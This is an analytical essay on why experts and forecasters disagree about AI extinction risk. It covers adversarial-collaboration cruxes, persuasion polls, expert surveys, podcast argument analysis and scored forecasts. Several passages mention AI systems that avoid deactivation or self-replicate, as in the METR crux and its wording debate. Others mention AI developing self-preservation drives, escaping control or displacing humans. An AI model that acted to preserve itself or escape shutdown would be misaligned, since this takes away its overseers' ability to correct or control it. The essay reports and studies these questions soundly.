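No single event on the list would bring the typical sceptic anywhere near 20%. One question described two AI disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or costing $1 billion, and the second at least ten times as bad. After both, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3%. The concerned started higher, and their median would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution in principle, but they gave this only a 5% chance.

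For half of the concerned participants, the best question on the list was worth at least 5.3% as much as knowing the answer to the main question, and for half of the sceptics it was worth at least 9.5% as much. These results consider one question at a time. Nobody forecast what they would think if several surprising things happened together, so the figure of about 5% for the METR crux is not a limit on how far the camps could converge by 2030. Adding up the figures for separate cruxes would not give their combined effect, because many of the events would tend to happen together.

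Six questions had no value of information for the median person in either camp. One was whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, and another was whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release. The median probability of a testing requirement was 80% among the concerned and 10% among the sceptics, but neither camp thought it had much bearing on catastrophe.

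The longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070, divided people differently. The concerned gave it a 43% chance and the sceptics 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would mean a higher risk, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some took it as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close.

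The mathematics question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. It would resolve as yes only if a panel of experts judged that prompts to an AI system had identified the key pieces of the solution. The sceptics thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did. By their own forecasts, though, a yes should change either group's estimate of AI risk very little. The median value of information among the sceptics was zero, and the concerned group's median estimate would be slightly lower after a yes than after a no.

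### Did they misunderstand each other?

After the XPT, some critics suspected that participants had not engaged with the strongest arguments for the other side. The 2023 project gave its participants much more opportunity to do so. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two camps' answers matched well. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics stressed how hard it is to kill everyone and how many things would have to go wrong. Sceptics knew that the concerned stressed fast progress, the difficulty of alignment and the commercial pressure on AI companies to cut corners.

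Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems fairer, because the organisers judged the match themselves, and a person can list an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants also complained that the other camp misunderstood them. Lack of effort is a less likely explanation for the disagreement, at least for the sceptics, who typically spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the project.

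### Disagreement about the long run

Both camps expected powerful AI to arrive by 2100, with median probabilities close to 90%. They defined it as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. The sceptics expected much more delay after it arrived, because they thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using such systems widely. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned camp gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

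At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the world's population, and a world in which the median person rates their life below 4 out of 10.

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
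| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned saw a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%. Adding the sceptics' medians for the three periods instead gives nearly 40%, and the two figures differ because medians need not add up. The camps are close whichever figure is used. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result and notes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

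But much of the agreement comes from changing the question. For the period before 2100, the sceptics' medians were 4% for a miserable world caused by people misusing AI and 2.5% for one that AI caused without anyone intending it. Their medians for three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%. The concerned group's median was 12% for just one kind, in which AI kills everyone on purpose. The two groups can therefore share a worry about AI over a thousand years and still disagree almost completely about whether it will kill everyone this century.

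The sceptics' higher long-run figures show that they were not dismissing AI as harmless. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The gap between the camps also did not depend mainly on whether a few people would survive in remote places. When asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group gave a probability of 32% and the sceptics gave 1%.

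### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI itself. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that other large animals have often died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see real systems behave dangerously, which is why the METR question mattered to some of them.

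One concerned participant described the difference as a choice between "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. A concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, humanity survives with a probability of 0.9⁴, or 66%, and the risk is 34%. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and with these invented numbers, the choice of what to list is enough to produce a gap roughly as large as the one in the study.

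Rosenberg and colleagues offer these worldviews as observations and did not measure them. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, sorts the disputed claims more systematically, into definitions, facts, causes and morals. The idea that deeper differences explain what the other tests don't is plausible but hard to refute with this study. Better evidence for it is that neither camp gave much weight to a change of mind among the other camp's experts. If the camps differed only about particular facts, each should expect the other to change its mind for good reasons.

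The organisers also noticed that the sceptics met deadlines more often and spent more time on each question. They wondered whether the sceptics were more conscientious, and some early readers suggested that the concerned participants might be more open to new experiences, but nobody tested either idea.

### What 22 people can show

The size of the gap does not show how far experts and forecasters disagree in general, because the organisers chose people for their opposed views. The way they chose the sceptics also makes the disagreement look more persistent. All 11 had been through the XPT's months of argument and still gave forecasts below 1%. A superforecaster who had moved to 3% during that debate would not have qualified, so the project mostly tested whether people who had resisted one round of arguments would resist another. No comparison group made forecasts without debating, so the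 effects of the discussions are hard to separate from those of the news.

One commentator outside the study thought the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting that the risk was a few percent, and would have read the result differently if they had all moved to 1% or 2%. That is a reason to take seriously how little their forecasts changed. But they had joined as "sceptics" after making low forecasts the year before, so they did have a position to defend.

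Small changes in opinion are also common when opponents work together on other subjects. Isch, Tetlock and Clark asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs (*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, 2025). About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had usually run new studies together, whereas the AI participants had only each other's arguments and two months of news.

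The conditional forecasts were unstable. The question about two AI disasters appeared twice, once with ten minutes to think and once with an hour. The median concerned participant put the risk if the disasters happened at 37% in the quick answers and 17% in the slow ones, so the same event would increase concern in one version and reduce it in the other. Individual answers to the slow version ranged from 6% to 90%. The concerned participants also expected new AI policies to affect their forecasts only slightly, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the project because of the political response to AI.

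Rosenberg and colleagues tested the ranking of cruxes by repeatedly drawing random groups of 11 from the participants, with some people appearing more than once. The top few questions for the concerned stayed near the top. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters changing their minds beat each rival in about 75% of the draws, but the order of most other questions was largely noise. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the individual forecasts and the code in *adversarial-collab*, so others can repeat the calculations.

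Another weakness is the wording of the cruxes, even that of the best one, the METR question. One outside reader could not tell what it meant by avoiding deactivation. It might require only that other copies of a system start automatically when someone shuts one down, or it might require the system to break into secure computing centres and run there, which for the largest models would take a whole team of engineers. James, one of the sceptics, objected that a model might have all three abilities "only barely" and pose little danger. A sceptic who pictures the easy version and a concerned participant who pictures the hard one would give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same event. Some of the disagreement the study measured on this crux may therefore have been about what the question meant.

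## Do the arguments move people? Familiarity, stated reasons and a before-and-after poll

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, both camps could list each other's best arguments. Most people have never studied those arguments, and some people who worry about AI think others would worry too if they studied them. An event at Harvard University in March 2026 offers a small test of this idea, because the audience gave their probabilities before and after hearing the case.

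### A talk at Harvard

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill us all. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

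*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after a public event attended by about 180. Respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if AI companies went largely unimpeded, choosing one of seven ranges from "under 5%" to "above 95%".

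The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. This overstates the change. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The wide ranges also distort individual changes, since a move from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points and a move from 41% to 59% would count as no change.

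How far people moved depended strongly on how much they said they already knew about the arguments:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

### Why the best-informed moved least

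Someone who already knows an argument learns nothing from hearing it again, so hearing it has a Bayes factor of one for that person. If the experts had already absorbed the case, a good talk should have moved newcomers a lot and experts hardly at all. The two experts who moved down may have found the objections more persuasive than the talk. Kestin and Soares mention one objection that might appeal to specialists: language models are trained on human writing, so they may capture human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

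But before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. If the arguments had already raised the experts' estimates, the experts should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. After the event, the correlation was negative (−0.25), so newcomers tended to leave more worried than people who had read far more. Perhaps the effect of a first encounter wears off, or further reading introduces people to the counterarguments. Or perhaps newcomers only attend a talk like this if they are already worried, while experts come for other reasons. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so the poll can't separate these explanations.

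The results also fit entrenchment, in which the experts would have kept their views whatever they heard. To distinguish this from absorption, researchers would need to show experts a strong argument that is new to them, not a talk summarising a published book. Experts who had merely absorbed the old arguments should respond to the new one, while entrenched experts should not.

Ten experts are too few to show much. If they had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal", there would have been about an 8% chance that none of them did. And if two people move, and each is equally likely to move up or down, both will move down a quarter of the time. People also described their own knowledge as "expert level" after the event, and someone who had just heard nothing surprising might have rated their earlier knowledge more highly for that reason.

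The Harvard audience was also unusual in starting at about 50%. AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The difference is probably in large part because the audience had chosen to attend, although the instruction to assume unimpeded development may also have raised their answers. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares gave the talk and was an author of the study, so he had an interest in the talk proving persuasive.

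People's confidence in their estimates rose along with the estimates, and it rose most among newcomers. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign of genuine updating. But a persuasive one-sided talk would also make people more confident, whether or not its arguments were sound.

### When people also read the objections

The Harvard study had no comparison group. A rougher poll of the American public shows why one would have helped. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 570 people read one of eleven short arguments and estimated, before and after, the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise was 1.3 percentage points.

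One of the eleven arguments was a dummy whose only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from the bottom at raising people's estimates, but third from the top in how compelling people found it. So at least some of the change in people's estimates in such polls has little to do with the content of the argument.

In an earlier round, which printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. When the organisers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

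The least effective argument in the main round was an appeal to expert opinion, which said that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%". One reader of the results suggested that people had moved towards the 5%. The public's starting estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, so 5% was reassuringly low for many people. People who treat expert opinion as evidence should also move towards the experts' figure.

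A live debate with strong speakers on both sides had a similar result. In Toronto in June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*). Global Nerdy reported that a clear majority of the audience began on the worried side, but that the sceptics had gained 4% of the vote by the end. The audience voted for a side rather than giving probabilities, so the result doesn't show how far anyone's estimate moved.

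If an organiser can reverse the direction of people's updates by adding or removing a few lines of counterargument, then their reaction to one exposure is a poor guide to what they would believe after hearing everything. The Harvard audience knew roughly what Soares would argue, and by the rule on expected credence they should not have expected to leave more worried on average. Their 29 upward moves don't prove that they were gullible, because they could not know beforehand how good the arguments would be, and all 29 moves were responses to the same piece of evidence, a single talk.

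### What AI experts know about the case for concern

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked AI experts how well they knew the main ideas of AI safety and whether they thought the risks were serious. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 personal contacts. Field received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field carried out the study.

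The answers formed two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving system, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the other saw future AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Experts who favoured the "tool" view also tended to want AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive sooner.

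These clusters are correlations, and many individuals did not fit neatly into either. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. For "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% knew at most the name. For the AI alignment problem, 33% knew at most the name.

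Ordinary specialisation explains part of the unfamiliarity in these figures, since 41% of the same experts knew no more than the name of Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning. Experts can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, although far fewer knew the term.

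Experts who knew more of these terms were somewhat more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it would account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

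Even this weak link could come mostly from the safety researchers, at most ten people. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate the risks, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for industry researchers. If the safety researchers also rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, they alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other hundred people.

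### Which way causation runs

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. But the link could also run the other way. Someone already worried about AI has a reason to read about scalable oversight, and may make a career of it, while someone who finds the worry silly probably won't read about it. Another belief could also drive both familiarity and worry. The safety researchers were much more inclined than the other experts to think that existing methods can produce AI better than the best scientists, and anyone who thinks so has more reason to study the dangers and to fear them.

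In an experiment within Field's survey, experts each read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then answered questions about their beliefs again. Three of the texts warned of dangers from technology: an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy, and a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

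This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptical experts only need to hear the case. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading is also little exposure to the arguments. Some experts' written comments do suggest that they understood the text and rejected it. One called it "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to predicting the future from a line on a graph, since by the same reasoning transistors would one day be smaller than physics allows.

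The other evidence on familiarity is only correlational. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found that those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. However, when asked how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an "extremely bad" outcome. The median for an "extremely good" outcome was 15% among those who had thought a lot and 10% among those who had thought little. Researchers who had thought more about the question therefore tended to expect larger effects from AI, including beneficial ones.

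The 2024 *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues) found that students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students choose their classes, so this too could reflect an interest they already had.

### What the two sides say they disagree about

If people disagreed mainly because they lacked information, their stated reasons should conflict mostly over facts. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, tests this on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many well-known figures have discussed AI in long interviews. It covers almost every episode from April 2018 to March 2026.

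The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five types. Factual premises are about what is or was the case, forecasts are about what will happen, and causal premises are about one thing leading to another, such as competition making companies careless. Definitional premises give the meaning of a term, and evaluative premises are about whether something is good or bad. Two models broke down each argument separately, and a third reconciled their results.

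The models then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person. They found 7,526 pairs with conflicting conclusions. Within these pairs, they looked for conflicting premises and picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two people settled the others.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often the type appears |
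|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causes and forecasts together account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Facts make up only half as large a share of these as of the arguments, and definitions make up the small remainder.

The study illustrates this with LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks by developing AI gradually and adding countermeasures as they go. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both would regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one, and whether past success with countermeasures is any guide to a failure that allows no second attempt.

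The language models may have overcounted disagreements about causal beliefs, the largest category here. In earlier work, Koçak and colleagues found that such models diagnose the sources of a conflict nearly as well as people do, but attribute too many conflicts to differences in causal beliefs. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found no invented content, but this check did not cover how the models had sorted the disagreements. Guests may also leave their values unstated. The models tried to infer them, and 42.5% of the evaluative premises they recorded were implicit.

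The low share of factual disputes is still evidence against a simple lack of information, but it is not decisive, because a person can also be unaware of a causal argument such as instrumental convergence. Field's survey suggests that many AI experts have never studied that argument. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation for someone like LeCun, who had debated the subject with Bengio and Tegmark. Koçak and colleagues expect disagreements about forecasts to shrink as evidence accumulates, and causal ones to narrow through research and critical tests, none of which people get from hearing the same arguments again.

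### How much of the gap more exposure could close

If thinking about extinction explained the whole difference between the AI researchers who had thought little about it (5%) and those who had thought a lot (9%), its effect would be a Bayes factor of about 1.9. The same factor would move a superforecaster from 0.38% to about 0.7%, still far below the XPT experts' 3%. It would move the median sceptic in the 2023 collaboration from 0.12% to about 0.23%, compared with the concerned group's median of 20%.

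The figure for the Harvard talk is similar. Among people who knew a little, the talk produced a rise of roughly 12 points from about 50%, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 1.6. Some sceptics might respond more strongly, particularly if they had rejected the case because of a simple misunderstanding. But eight weeks of debate barely moved the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration.

More exposure to the arguments could also narrow the gap by lowering the high estimates. In Field's survey, the most concerned experts knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning, so they too may be unfamiliar with some relevant arguments. Nobody has yet randomly assigned experts to study the other side's case for months and questioned them again a year later.

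## Scored forecasts: who has been right so far, and what that proves

Arguments changed few minds in these studies, but some of the participants' predictions can now be checked. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored XPT participants on 38 questions with known answers, out of 172 (counting each date for the same question separately). The 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

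Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 57th, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Larger differences in skill did show up in the scores, with educated members of the public 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

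Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) cites a long study of political forecasts in which experts also lost to crude extrapolation. It notes that AI may look even harder to predict, because progress depends on scientific breakthroughs. But it finds reason for optimism in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, which have progressed steadily over long periods even though nobody can foresee single breakthroughs.

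Two climate technologies made much less progress than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from the superforecasters and 600,000 from the experts.

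### Four surprises in AI

Both groups made the opposite mistake with AI, underestimating how well language models would score on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. A year later, several systems had perfect scores there, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

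The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The experts did better on all four questions, though not well. On the olympiad question, a forecast of 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and a forecast of 2.3% has 0.95, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The two groups had made similar forecasts for AI's results on standard tests in 2030, so they seem to have differed mainly over how soon the scores would rise.

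Each ratio in the table is a Bayes factor in favour of the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the factors would multiply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

Someone who began undecided between the two views would then be 98.5% sure that the experts' was the better one.

But the results were not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them. Anyone who learned that MATH scores had risen sharply should have raised their forecast for the olympiad. Suppose, with invented figures, that progress was either fast or slow, and that each of the four results had a 50% chance if it was fast and a 2% chance if it was slow. To match their average forecasts, the experts would have to have given fast progress a 47% chance and the superforecasters 16%. The four results together leave almost no doubt that progress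 was fast, but because they are all evidence of that one fact, the experts get credit for it only once. The Bayes factor in their favour is therefore 47/16, or about 2.9.

Participants forecast each result separately, so nobody knows how closely they thought the results were linked. Since similar models produced all four, a factor near 3 seems more realistic than one near 65.

The climate results give another reason for caution. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may tend to be optimistic about their own field, in which case the AI experts were partly lucky that theirs progressed so quickly. Two fields are too few to show whether the AI experts had better insight or were just more optimistic.

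### From AI progress to extinction

Suppose an observer initially trusts both groups equally and averages their medians for extinction from AI by 2100, which gives 1.7%. She then treats being right about AI progress as equally strong evidence of being right about extinction. A Bayes factor of 3 would raise the weight she puts on the experts' 3% from a half to three-quarters, and her estimate to 2.3%. A factor of 65 would raise her estimate to just under 3%. Even the most generous reading of the benchmark results therefore less than doubles her estimate.

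She also has good reason not to give them full weight, because a forecaster could be excellent at predicting test scores and poor at predicting extinction. Predicting a test score takes knowledge of how fast language models improve, but predicting extinction also takes a view on whether companies can control much more capable systems, how governments will react to early accidents, and how hard it is to kill everyone.

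The XPT participants' forecasts assuming AGI by 2070 showed that they expected faster progress to close only part of the gap. Even if a typical superforecaster treated the four results as proof that AGI would arrive by then, their forecast would be only 1%, compared with the experts' 6%. High scores on four tests are much weaker evidence than such proof.

Nor will survival to 2030 do much to settle the matter. The experts' median for extinction from AI by then was 0.02%, and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. The experts' figure is 200 times higher, yet both groups were almost certain that humanity would survive. The Bayes factor from survival is

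0.999999 / 0.9998 ≈ 1.0002

in favour of the superforecasters. It would take about 3,500 independent results of that strength to double the odds that they were right. Survival all the way to 2100 would give a factor of only 1.03.

Another XPT question may be more informative: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 (0.99 divided by 0.91). The superforecasters could therefore lose a lot of credibility from one surprise, and would need many uneventful results to gain as much. This is fair, because anyone can gain a little credibility at a time by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen.

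### Do accurate forecasters worry less?

Comparing individuals avoids some of the problems of comparing groups. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the 38 questions and looked at each quarter's median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were close to zero for every long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. If good short-range forecasters had been consistently more or less worried than the others, that would have been a reason to give their estimates more weight.

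This analysis could have missed a moderate link between forecasting skill and worry about AI, in either direction. A score on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which weakens the correlation between scores and anything related to skill. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and its true correlation with views on AI risk is 0.3. The correlation between scores and those views would then be only about 0.15 (0.3 multiplied by the square root of a quarter). With 169 participants, that is about the smallest correlation a researcher could distinguish from chance.

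The participants were also a select group who differed little in accuracy, and much of what they were scored on had nothing to do with AI. Skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen two years ahead may be a poor guide to judgement about AI at the end of the century. Still, the near-zero correlation means that neither camp can claim the best forecasters are clearly on its side.

Records of long-range accuracy are rare. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts from Tetlock's study of political experts, made in 1988 and 1997, that could not all be resolved until 2022. The researchers chose two slow-moving subjects with known causes (changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons) to give the forecasters a "sporting chance". Extinction from AI has no comparable history to learn from, so even forecasters with a good record on borders may not be reliable about it. The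 XPT's 2030 questions will at least show whether people who were accurate over eight years differ in their views on long-run risk from those who were accurate over two.

### Accuracy is not calibration

Two forecasters can be equally accurate but differ greatly in calibration. Suppose one says 50% on each of ten questions, and five of the events happen. She is perfectly calibrated, and her average Brier score is 0.25. A colleague is 90% sure of his answer to each of ten questions and gets seven right. His average score is also 0.25, from seven scores of 0.01 and three of 0.81. He knows more than she does, but he is overconfident, and anyone relying on his 90% forecasts should treat them as 70%. Near-equal accuracy in the XPT therefore doesn't show that both groups' probabilities were well calibrated.

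Superforecasters have a stronger general forecasting record than domain experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, most of the superforecasters on the LEAP panel qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. Domain experts did not have to pass any such test.

Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores from several sources, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the results. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where they had given very low probability to a score as high as the actual one. Superforecasters from the prediction platform Hypermind missed by the widest margin. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those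 of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

That looks like a failure to update, since the superforecasters had a clear miss to learn from and repeated it. But the experiment covered only a few benchmarks that all rose together, so it has the same weakness as the XPT's four results. Hypermind's forecasters were also a different group from the XPT's.

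These results don't test very low probabilities such as 0.38%. Testing those would take hundreds of independent questions. The benchmark forecasts suggest that superforecasters sometimes give too little probability to fast change in AI, but the data can't show whether they also give too little probability to harm from AI.

### A worried group's forecasts for 2025

Another set of scores comes from people who were unusually concerned about AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 volunteers took a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and predicted how AI would develop that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most of the volunteers had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters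 thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction.

Some volunteers also gave a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
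| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
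| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, about 81% of the ranges contained the result, almost exactly what good calibration requires. The ranges for revenue were much too narrow or too low. However, the 906 ranges people submitted cover only seven events. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same event, so a single outcome could raise or lower the whole group's score.

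The volunteers did less well on questions more directly about danger. They estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in several areas. Their median forecasts were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. The forecasters had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons, so a group that was very worried about AI in general underestimated one of the specific risks. However, OpenAI sets its own ratings and may raise one as a precaution.

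These results show that people can be very worried about AI and still make sensible forecasts about the next year. Whether worried people forecast better is unknown, because no comparable group of sceptics answered the same questions. In the closest comparison, volunteers within the group who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, while those who expected them later averaged +0.059 (higher is better). That difference could easily be due to chance.

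Epoch AI suggests one reason for the tie. Some people expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly. Others expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean much for the real world. The second group will agree with people who think human-level AI is imminent about next year's scores, so the results can't show which of them is right.

The people with the boldest forecasts had mixed results. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities surge. The group reports in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that two of its members made their worst forecasts on RE-Bench and a third on SWE-bench Verified, in each case by predicting too much progress. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) pointed out that one of the scenario's curves had AI reliably completing four-hour software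 tasks by the end of 2025. The matching figure for GPT-5, released that summer, was 25 minutes.

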